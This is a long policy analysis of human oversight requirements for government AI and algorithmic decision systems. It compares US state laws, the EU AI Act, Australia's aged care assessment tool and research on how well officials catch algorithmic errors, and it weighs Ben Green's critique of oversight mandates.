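Montana's House Bill 178, passed in 2025, is the simplest of the three. If a government body's AI produces a recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights or benefits, a human in an appropriate position of responsibility must review it. This duty depends on the possible effect on the person, so an agency can't avoid it by calling the output a recommendation. The law's weakness is that an officer who approves 60 recommendations an hour might still count as reviewing them, unless a court reads the requirement for a responsible person as demanding real consideration.

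Texas chose a test closer to the federal one. Senate Bill 1964, also from 2025, applies "heightened scrutiny" to AI that makes a consequential decision alone or is a controlling factor in one. It excludes AI used for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improving completed human work or detecting decision patterns. These exclusions closely resemble the four European conditions, but Texas has no equivalent of the EU rule that denies the exemptions to any system that profiles people. A Texan agency therefore has more room to describe a fraud score as preparatory. Texas also leaves much of what human oversight must involve to a state code of ethics and to standards, whereas Montana puts a review duty in the statute.

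New York went furthest at first. The LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, would have barred state agencies from using automated decision-making for public assistance, or where it materially affected a person's rights, safety or welfare, without continuing and meaningful human review. The legislature amended the Act early in 2025 to focus much more on an inventory of the state's AI systems and on protecting public employees, so descriptions of the original bill do not reliably show what a New York claimant can now demand. The change also illustrates a problem with very broad triggers. A ban that covers anything with a material effect on a person's welfare applies to an enormous number of systems, which gives agencies strong reasons to resist it before it takes effect.

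### Three tools on the two lists

Suppose a benefits agency uses three AI tools. The first matches each applicant's address with the population register, the second ranks claims by their risk of fraud, and the third is a website chatbot that answers questions about benefits. The Commission's draft examples cover the second directly, but applying them to the first and third takes some reasoning by analogy.

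**The address matcher** looks like a narrow procedural task. Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example, and turning "Flat 2, 14 Mill Rd" into a standard entry is similar work. If the tool does only this, the provider can reasonably claim the European exemption. In the United States, a standardised address is not a principal basis for refusing anyone.

Yet small clerical errors can do serious harm. If the agency processes 420 claims a day and the tool gets 1 per cent of addresses wrong, about four people a day may never receive a letter asking for documents, and some will lose their benefit for failing to reply. A provider that counts only the tool's direct effect on eligibility will miss this harm. Having an official check all 420 addresses would be excessive, but the agency could check a person's address before stopping their payment for failing to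 reply. Neither list requires this check for a tool classified as minor.

The answer changes if the agency uses the same tool to find claimants who share an address and may be hiding a partner's income. The tool is then helping to evaluate who is entitled to a benefit, and is probably profiling claimants. The European exemption would no longer apply. Under the US test, the agency could still argue that a match only starts an inquiry, but not if it suspends payments as soon as two names appear at one address.

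**The fraud ranking** is the easiest case in Europe. The European Commission treats a tool that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, even if a human case handler then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The profiling exclusion also rules out the exemption. Annex III excepts tools for detecting financial fraud, but only in its entry on credit scores, so the exception does not cover a benefits agency's tool.

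US federal agencies have a better argument for leaving such a tool out. If the ranking sends 42 of the day's 420 claims to an investigator who spends two days gathering evidence on each, her findings are the principal basis for any refusal. But if payments stop during the investigation, the ranking is the principal basis for choosing who goes without money in the meantime. An agency that considers only the final decision would overlook that harm.

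**The benefits chatbot** is the hardest case. If it gives only opening hours and links to forms, it does not evaluate anyone and should fall outside both lists. But suppose it asks a woman about her wages and rent, then tells her that she does not qualify. If she believes it and never applies, there is no decision for an official to check or for her to appeal.

The Commission's examples support different answers about whether the woman's chatbot is high-risk. The Commission treats a chatbot that gives a case handler legal answers about a specific claim as high-risk, but exempts one that only supplies facts such as the applicant's age. It also counts a screening program that checks eligibility before inviting people as high-risk, even though nobody has applied. These examples suggest that the woman's chatbot is high-risk, because it evaluates her eligibility. However, the Commission excludes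 a tool that helps people apply for credit, even if it tells them how their answers may affect the chance of approval, as long as it plays no part in the formal assessment. An agency could argue that its chatbot plays no part in the formal assessment either.

The first comparison is better. Annex III covers evaluating a person's eligibility for public benefits, whether or not the evaluation is part of a formal decision. A discouraged borrower can also try another lender, while the woman has only one benefits agency. The US definition is less certain to apply. Counting the statement that she does not qualify as an action affecting her access to a government service fits the memorandum's purpose better, but an agency could argue that it took no decision or action based on the chatbot's answer.

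| Tool | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Who classifies it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address matcher, standardising entries | Probably exempt | Probably not high-impact | EU: provider. US: agency |
| Address matcher, looking for hidden partners | High-risk | High-impact if a match stops payment | Same |
| Fraud ranking | High-risk | Arguable if an investigator makes her own findings; stronger case if payments stop at once | Same |
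| Chatbot giving general information | Outside the list | Not high-impact | Same |
| Chatbot telling a person she does not qualify | Probably high-risk | Arguable | Same |

Human oversight of the chatbot would also have to work differently, since an official cannot usefully approve each answer while the woman waits. The agency could have staff read a sample of conversations in which the chatbot told people that they did not qualify, and contact those it had misled. It could do so only if it kept the conversations and had a way to reach people. A simpler precaution would be to stop the chatbot from telling people that they are ineligible, and have it offer the application form or a conversation with an official instead.

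## What the overseeing official needs: information, authority, competence and time

A trigger establishes only that somebody must oversee a system. Whether a benefits officer can catch a wrong refusal depends on what her screen shows, whether she may change the result, how well she knows the program and the law, and how much time she has. The EU's AI Act describes some of these conditions, but agencies won't have to provide them for the uses it lists until December 2027 at the earliest.

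### The AI Act's division of labour

Article 14 of the Act binds the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
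- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

The company that sells the fraud-scoring program might therefore have to warn the officer that the score is unreliable for people with several employers, and give her a way to reject it.

Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The officer needs both articles, because a manager can forbid her to use the override button that a provider has built. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. "Support" could well include time, but Article 26 also leaves the agency free to organise its own resources, which an understaffed agency could cite in its defence.

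The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before an authority acts on it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate, and authorities in those areas are the most likely to use the technology.

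Data-protection regulators' joint 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR call for a human reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, addresses the practical side in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues, but offers no legal interpretation. The system must give the overseer a means to intervene, and she must have the information to evaluate its decisions, the freedom to override them and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm.

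The EDPS treats overseers' intentions largely as a product of management. Its example is Robodebt, where it attributes staff's failure to review debt notices properly partly to targets that rewarded volume. An officer whose manager counts closed files has a reason to avoid the difficult ones, however well she understands the software.

### Information: the reasons behind a flag

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit for the risk that they were incorrect. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why the model had given an application a high score.

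One of the reasons was nationality. The model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, which the Dutch data-protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. An official who had seen "not a Dutch citizen" on her screen could have objected to it or at least discounted it. If she saw only that the file was high-risk, she would naturally look for something wrong, and a childcare claim usually contains some small mistake or missing document.

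Showing officials the reasons for each selection would have given them a chance to notice that the model was selecting people unfairly, before the repayment rules harmed those people. It would not have prevented all the harm, because the tax authority also demanded repayment of the entire benefit over minor errors, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts accepted for years. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, some for sums they could never repay, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

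A useful explanation gives the benefits officer something she can check. Suppose a claim scores 84. If she sees only that number, she has to search three months of bank statements for whatever produced the score. If the screen adds "deposits in March exceed declared income by $600", she can open the March statement, find that the claimant's last employer paid February's wages late, and reject the score. The explanation makes her check more accurate and much shorter.

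She also needs to see any evidence the program did not use. If the claimant sent a letter explaining the late wages, the screen should show that the program did not process it and should link to it. A reviewer who sees only the program's inputs can confirm its arithmetic and little else. Under Robodebt, an official could have divided the annual income by 26 again, got the same average, and still raised a debt that did not exist.

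The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence level for each output and refer unclear cases to a person, such as when a welfare program finds a conflict between income records and declared income. This would help with the $600, but a program can report high confidence in a wrong output, especially in circumstances its designers never considered. The EDPS also warns that a coherent explanation can make a bad recommendation more persuasive, and researchers have measured this effect in experiments. An agency should therefore test its explanations on files with known errors rather than assume that more explanation means better review.

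The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, an agency can ask the officer to record her own view before she sees the program's, as in the draft rule for the triage nurse. The drawback, as at the triage desk, is that the program then saves little or no labour on the cases she reviews.

### Authority: Australia's aged care tool

Since November 2025, Australian aged care assessors have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, a computer program whose results they cannot override. The assessor enters information about an older person's abilities, existing help and complications. One algorithm then sets the person's level of funding for help at home, and another sets their priority.

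The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, show how the department limited assessors' authority to override the tool. According to talking points from October 2025, assessors who recommend ongoing home support must accept the tool's result. The software still had an override function, which prompted them for a reason, but they were to use it only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any other overrides with the organisations that employ the assessors, as part of managing those organisations' contracts. In a prepared answer, the department also said that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people.

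According to HelloCare (2026), a news site about aged care, assessors had been told that they would be able to apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results. It also reports that Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, saw the final version as a betrayal of the group's intentions.

The department relied on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which lists the criteria for each funding level. In *Senate Speech*, opposition senator Scarr (2026) objected that the rule does not mention overrides and that the ban on them appears only in a user guide. However, a rule that sets the criteria for every level can exclude a different level without mentioning overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, accepted in his report of 26 October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman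 Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He thought the law should change, and he also concluded that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" (quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

There was a reasonable case for the restriction, because the aged care budget is limited and two assessors may recommend different amounts for people with similar needs. An algorithm gives the same funding for the same answers. In the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defended the reform by describing the old process, under which some people waited ten months for an assessment. But letting assessors disagree with the algorithm need not bring that delay back, because they have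 already met the applicant and formed a view. And giving the same funding for the same answers is fair only if the answers record everything that matters. Someone whose condition is getting worse needs an assessor who can allow for further decline. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint to the Ombudsman, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

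The evidence for letting the algorithm decide alone was also thin. The department told assessors that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments in a 2023 trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department. Its report, included in the released papers, mainly assesses whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. The report's scope did not include whether the system could replace the human decision-maker, and Taylor Fry called a period of running it without any effect on funding "prudent". The department told the Ombudsman that it had later adjusted the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

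None of this shows how often the algorithm is wrong, and the Ombudsman did not try to measure it. Requests for review give a rough indication. HelloCare counted 989 between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. Some of that increase may reflect publicity, or anger at not being able to argue with the assessor. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the department told a Senate committee it had finalised 181 of about 800 requests and changed the decision in 24 of those 181, or 13 per cent.

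The share of wrong results is probably lower among all assessments than among reviewed ones, because people who ask for a review have stronger grounds for complaint on average. But the department had not yet finalised the other 600 or so requests, which suggests that older people need a faster way to correct mistakes than writing to it.

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a joint bill from the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock to restore the override, as the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records. The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. A Senate committee has also urged the government to change the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government preferred to let assessors send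 difficult cases to the System Governor, the aged care statute's title for the head of the department. The department also planned an editing function, which The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes. The proposals differ in who may correct a result and on what grounds.

| Arrangement | Who can change the result | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
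| Internal review | The department | The person asks in writing within 28 days |
| Editing function | The assessor, by amending the answers | The recorded assessment needs changing |
| Government's escalation route, expected in January 2027 | The System Governor | Exceptional circumstances |
| Senate bill | The assessor | She believes the tool has underestimated need or priority |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests |

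The editing function is useful if the assessor has made a mistake. But if every answer is correct and the result is still wrong, the assessor can help only by changing a true answer. The woman may then get the right funding, but her record will be false, and the department will find no error when it uses such records to check its algorithm. An open override with a written reason would show the department where the tool fails.

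Escalation preserves that information. The trade news site Aged Care Insite quotes the minister's promise of a "practical, responsible safety net" for people whose circumstances "don't fit neatly into a tool". But each escalated case needs a second official, so either few cases will be escalated or a backlog will form.

The Senate bill would give the power to override to assessors, who have the relevant knowledge, but only to raise a result. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. With a fixed budget, each increase leaves less for the people still waiting. The Ombudsman's wording is better balanced, since a clinically inappropriate result can be too high as well as too low. Either version could also require a reason for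 each override and regular monitoring of who overrides and how often, safeguards the department had already built.

Legal authority alone would not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The EDPS recounts that advisers could override the grouping, but had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared questions from their superiors. An Australian assessor who regained the power to override could easily end up in the same position if her employer worried about its contract with the department.

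### Competence: the program and the subject

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not verified that all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. Letting an assessor overrule the algorithm may not improve the decision if she lacks the training to recognise a progressive disease. This is a reason to check qualifications before restoring the override, but a weak reason to withhold it, because the algorithm depends on the same assessor's answers.

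Officials can be experts in a subject without knowing how to interpret a program that assesses it. In the Basque Country, police and later judges used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores and were unsure how much weight to give them. A judge may know a lot about violent relationships and still not know whether a score of 18 is high, or how often people with that score go on to attack someone.

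The EDPS lists what training should cover. Applied to the benefits officer, it would include:

- how the program produces its score, which data it uses and where it performs badly
- past files in which it was wrong, such as the claimant whose late wages looked like hidden income
- what she must do to accept or reject a recommendation, and what she must write down
- how to take over a case or report that the program is malfunctioning
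- which mistake she should worry about more, a wrong refusal or a wrong payment
- how to judge questions without a clear right answer, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for leaving a job.

The past files are probably the most useful part of the training. An officer who hears a general lecture on automation bias learns that the program can be wrong, but not what a wrong result looks like. The agency already has suitable examples in the appeals it has lost, and it can add new ones whenever it updates the program.

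A course certificate doesn't show that an official still notices errors six months later. Airports test their screeners' attention by inserting realistic images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures at unpredictable moments and telling the screener at once whether she found them. A benefits agency could similarly add invented claims with known errors to the queue. If one file in every hundred were a test and took 12 minutes, an agency with 10,000 files a month would spend 20 hours on testing. It would learn how many errors its officers catch, which signatures and training records don't show.

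Automation can also reduce the knowledge that reviewers depend on. If software handles the simple claims, a new officer may see only the difficult ones, without having learned what an ordinary claim looks like. An agency could have new staff decide some claims from start to finish without the program. It could then also compare their decisions with the program's.

### Time: minutes for each file

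Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, and an officer needs 12 minutes for each one to read the documents, consider the score and record a reason. Reviewing every case takes 2,000 hours a month. If each officer has 140 hours a month for reviews after leave, meetings and training, the agency needs slightly more than 14 officers.

If the agency employs three officers, they have 420 hours between them, or about two and a half minutes per file. An officer might open one bank statement in that time, but she could not compare it with the payslips, read the claimant's letter and decide whether an exception applies. Even with an excellent explanation, full authority and a week's training, she will have to accept most recommendations because she lacks the time to check them.

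An average of 12 minutes can hide the same problem on a smaller scale. If nine files in ten take eight minutes and the tenth takes 48, the average is 12. A manager who enforces 12 minutes as a limit will cut short the review of the one file that most needs a person. The agency should use the average to estimate how many staff it needs, and let officers decide how to divide their hours among files.

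It also matters how the agency arrived at the 12 minutes. An agency can time experienced officers as they review a mixture of real files without a target, or it can divide its existing staff's hours by the number of files and treat the result as sufficient. The EDPS advises that the time needed depends on the task, since confirming what a photograph shows is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. This advice is sensible, but it gives no number that an outsider could enforce. A regulator could judge much better whether officers have enough time by asking for both the measured time for a proper review and the time that officers actually spend.

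### Which decisions to review

An agency with three officers can't review every file properly, but their 420 hours are enough for 2,100 reviews of 12 minutes each, so it has to choose which files to review. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the program recommends refusing 1,000 of the 10,000 claims and paying the other 9,000, and that 100 of the refusals and 180 of the payments are wrong.

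| Form of review | Hours a month | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, before it takes effect | 2,000 | All 280 errors, if officers recognise them | Patterns that appear only across many files |
| Random sample of 500, afterwards | 100 | About 5 wrong refusals and 9 wrong payments, and a rough error rate | About 266 of the individual errors |
| Every refusal, before it takes effect | 200 | All 100 wrong refusals, if officers recognise them | All 180 wrong payments |
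| Monitoring of the whole system | 40 (assumed) | Sudden changes, and differences between groups | Which person's decision is wrong |

In theory, reviewing every decision offers the most protection. It suits a small programme with serious consequences, such as removing children from their parents. In a large programme, officers spend most of their time on payments that nobody disputes. They can also miss unfairness that a single file doesn't reveal. A Dutch official who checked one family at a time could not see that foreign parents' files reached her desk more often.

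**Sampling** shows the agency how well the program works but does little for the people outside the sample. The EDPS points out that reviewers usually examine sampled decisions after those decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened. Sampling can also miss errors that affect small groups. If the program wrongly refuses 20 seasonal workers, a random 5 per cent sample will include one of them on average, and has a better than one-in-three chance of including none. The agency can improve on this by sampling riskier decisions more heavily. If it chose 300 refusals and 200 payments instead of 500 files at random, it would expect to examine 30 of the 100 wrong refusals in the same 100 hours.

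**Reviewing only adverse decisions** has officers check the cases where a mistake hurts the claimant most, before the letter goes out. In this example, it takes a tenth of the resources of full review. But it never checks approved payments, so an agency that relied on it alone would not discover that it was overpaying people, and might demand the money back years later. Officers who see only proposed refusals may also come to regard refusal as normal. Mixing in a few approved claims, with the recommendation hidden, would help with both problems.

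The agency also has to define "adverse" carefully. If an older Australian needs level 5 funding but receives level 3, her application has been approved, but she gets less help than she should. A duty to review only refusals would not cover her case. The duty should cover any decision that gives a person less than she asked for or less than she had before, even if officials then have many more files to review.

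**Monitoring the whole system** catches problems that individual review misses. If refusals rise from 1,000 to 1,600 in the month after a software update, someone should find out why before the next letters go out. Comparing refusal rates by nationality might have exposed the Dutch model's effect early. But monitoring works only by comparison. If a program has wrongly refused 100 people every month since its launch, those errors won't show up as a change in the figures, and only someone who reads the files will discover them.

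These forms work better together. The agency could review all 1,000 refusals, sample 200 payments and spend 40 hours on monitoring. That would take 280 hours, the work of two of its three officers. The third could give a full review to 700 claimants who asked for one, or could act as a second reader. The EDPS says a second reader can either check the first officer's decision or decide the case without seeing it. Separate decisions are less likely to repeat the same mistake, but at 12 minutes each the third officer could read only 700 of the 1,000 refusals. The agency would do best to reserve her for refusals that would leave someone without any income.

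## How well people catch a machine's errors

An officer who has 12 minutes for a file, all the documents and the power to change the result can still make an agency's decisions worse. She may miss the program's mistakes and may overturn results that were right. Her review improves accuracy only if she removes more errors than she adds.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a program gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. The officer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the program's correct results. Review reduces the number of errors only if

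*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all cases that she puts right, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

If a program decides 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5 per cent, it makes 500 errors. An officer who corrects 30 per cent of them fixes 150. But if she also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct results, she adds 190 errors, and the agency ends up with 540 instead of 500. At that rate of wrong overrides, she would have to correct more than 38 per cent of the program's errors to reduce the total.

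Even 2 per cent can do harm because it applies to a much larger group of cases. The table keeps *f* at 2 per cent and varies the quality of the program.

| Program's error rate | Share of errors the officer must catch for review to help |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 8% |
| 10% | More than 18% |
| 5% | More than 38% |
| 2% | More than 98% |
| 1% | Impossible, even if she catches every error |

If an agency cuts its program's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, an officer's review can go from useful to harmful, even though she works exactly as she did before.

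The formula also strengthens the case for concentrating review on refusals. In the earlier example of an agency with three officers, 100 of the 1,000 proposed refusals were wrong, and so were 180 of the 9,000 proposed payments. If officers again wrongly override 2 per cent of the correct proposals, they need to catch 18 per cent of the wrong refusals to correct as many errors as they introduce, but 98 per cent of the wrong payments.

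The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept. If wrongly refusing a claimant is three times as bad as wrongly paying one, the threshold for refusals falls from 18 per cent to 6 per cent. The formula also ignores a claimant's interest in having somebody listen to her. Still, an agency that defends its human check as a protection against errors should have some idea of *d* and *f*. Research suggests that both depend heavily on the setting.

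### Allegheny County: screeners who resisted wrong scores

Some of the best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether a social worker should investigate. Since August 2016, they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated by a program from public records, that estimates the risk of later events such as the child's removal from home. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows the investigation as mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

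After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros for families that had a history. Screeners had been working with some wrong scores, which created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017 and compared the scores screeners saw with scores recalculated afterwards.

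Screeners sent for investigation 66 per cent of the cases that the program showed as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it had wrongly shown as mandatory. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose recalculated score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. The follow-up visits suggest that they chose well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose recalculated score was higher, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

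The screeners used the program's score. Before the launch they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent. But they still departed from the score, even when that meant asking a supervisor.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some likely reasons. The screeners had heard the call, which the program had not used, and they could look up the family's records themselves. They had time to do so and had learned the job before the score existed. The screen showed only a number. With a list of reasons, the screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have decided they needn't look at the original records. It is unclear whether staff who joined after 2016 and had always worked with the score would do as well.

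The researchers could not vary the working conditions, so their explanations are informed guesses. They also measured errors against the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Screeners still sent 57 per cent of the wrong mandatory flags for investigation. They rejected the other 43 per cent, but they also rejected 34 per cent of all mandatory flags, so much of their resistance had little to do with the fault. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because a screener can have a good reason to close a case that the program correctly scores as high-risk. But the screeners' skill at spotting wrong flags is measured by the gap between the two rejection rates, which is fairly small at nine percentage points.

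### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment on whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI, and the result was less encouraging. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented the experiment at a 2024 conference in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

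In February 2023 the researchers asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood for performance in a job. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back, which stood for reliability as a borrower. The researchers used the results to build AI systems that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out. The generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

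That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

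The warning did little to protect applicants, as the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. They lost that tendency with the fair AI and favoured men with the generic one. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not remove their existing bias over nationality.

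Yet when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, these people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. In an early account of the project, the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that they "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed not automation bias but algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program even when doing so would improve their decisions. Even so, the AI's weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of their discrimination between men and women.

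The payment may explain part of this. The generic systems predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones in the researchers' tests, so a professional who wanted to earn more had a reason not to correct for the generic systems' bias. In interviews, 13 participants described a similar pressure at work. They saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also said they needed more guidance on when to override the system, and that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

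The professionals in this hiring and lending experiment chose between two strangers using only six characteristics, so they had little to investigate. A benefits officer, by contrast, may have a payslip that contradicts the program's output. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people will correct a known bias than of whether they can find a hidden mistake.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

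Three experiments in the Netherlands, published between 2021 and 2023, came closer to government work. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result but also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Its participants showed what researchers call selective adherence. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

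The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, and they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but nobody knows how long any such effect lasts.

These results suggest that an officer's overrides may help some groups more than others. If she questions flags against claimants who remind her of herself and accepts flags against those who don't, her review could make the agency less fair even if her overall rate of corrections looks respectable. The results do not show that officials catch errors, because someone who trusts a program as much as she trusts an expert may still trust both too much.

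### The wider record, and programs that write

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the person, and to increase it where the AI was not. This fits the table above, in which a more accurate program leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that she could wrongly change.

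The comparison is demanding because a combination can do better than the officer working alone and still do worse than the program. An agency that cannot lawfully let the program decide by itself would want to know how well the officer does with and without it, which the review's main result does not measure.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks that involved making a decision, but gains in tasks that involved creating something. An agency might use a language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, both to draft letters and to recommend decisions. The average results suggest that the officer's letters could improve while her decisions got worse.

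The Allegheny and European results concern scores and grades, so they do not transfer easily to such programs. A score of 84 gives the officer one thing to check against the file, but a two-page medical summary contains dozens of statements, and its worst mistake may be an omission, as in the earlier example of the claimant who could not stand for long. The summary's confident prose may also make an officer less inclined to read the original. That fear is reasonable, but the effect has not been measured. An agency could test it cheaply by asking officers to check summaries with an important fact removed.

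### Green's case against oversight requirements

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan draws a harsher conclusion from the research. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on controversial risk scores. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

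Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The power to override results is of little use if people misjudge which ones to override. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges make the opposite mistake by regularly overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

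Giving people more information about a program does not reliably help them catch its errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust a program's advice more even when it was wrong, and another in which people found it harder to spot a model's errors when they could see how it worked. Automation bias also persists after training and after instructions to check the system. Underlying these problems is the old puzzle that an agency usually buys a program because it expects the program to do better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the program is wrong.

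Green's second objection is that the requirement makes bad tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence, and if the score can change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough instead of relying on the judge to correct it.

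The requirement also shifts blame from the people who supply and choose a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline, while the people who had chosen the system could blame its failure on the officers' sloppy work.

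### Justification and public approval first

Green wants an agency to justify a high-stakes program before using it, and then to obtain public approval. He does not want governments to let the software run without a human.

The written justification would first have to show that the program should be used in the decision at all. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, whether to use the program depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how far careful testing supports its use.

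| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Program is not trustworthy | Mainly people; use the program only if research shows a benefit | People only |
| Program is trustworthy | Mainly or only the program | Mainly people; use the program only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the program are to work together, the agency must also produce evidence that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who will use the program. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the officials and the program after launch.

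It would then publish the justification and wait for approval. For local government, the model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes a version of the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded to them.

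Under the scheme, a well-tested program could decide on the electricity grant for pensioners on its own. Robodebt would have had great difficulty passing, because the department's own analysis had shown that averaging usually gave a different figure from the one staff calculated by hand.

### How far the critique reaches

The evidence against human reviewers is less uniform than Green suggests. He mentions the Allegheny study in half a sentence and contrasts it with other research in which a program's errors made experts' judgments worse. But Allegheny is one of the few places where researchers have studied how trained officials handle wrong scores in real cases. If screeners do better when they have separate information, time and experience, legislators could require agencies to provide those conditions instead of abandoning human review.

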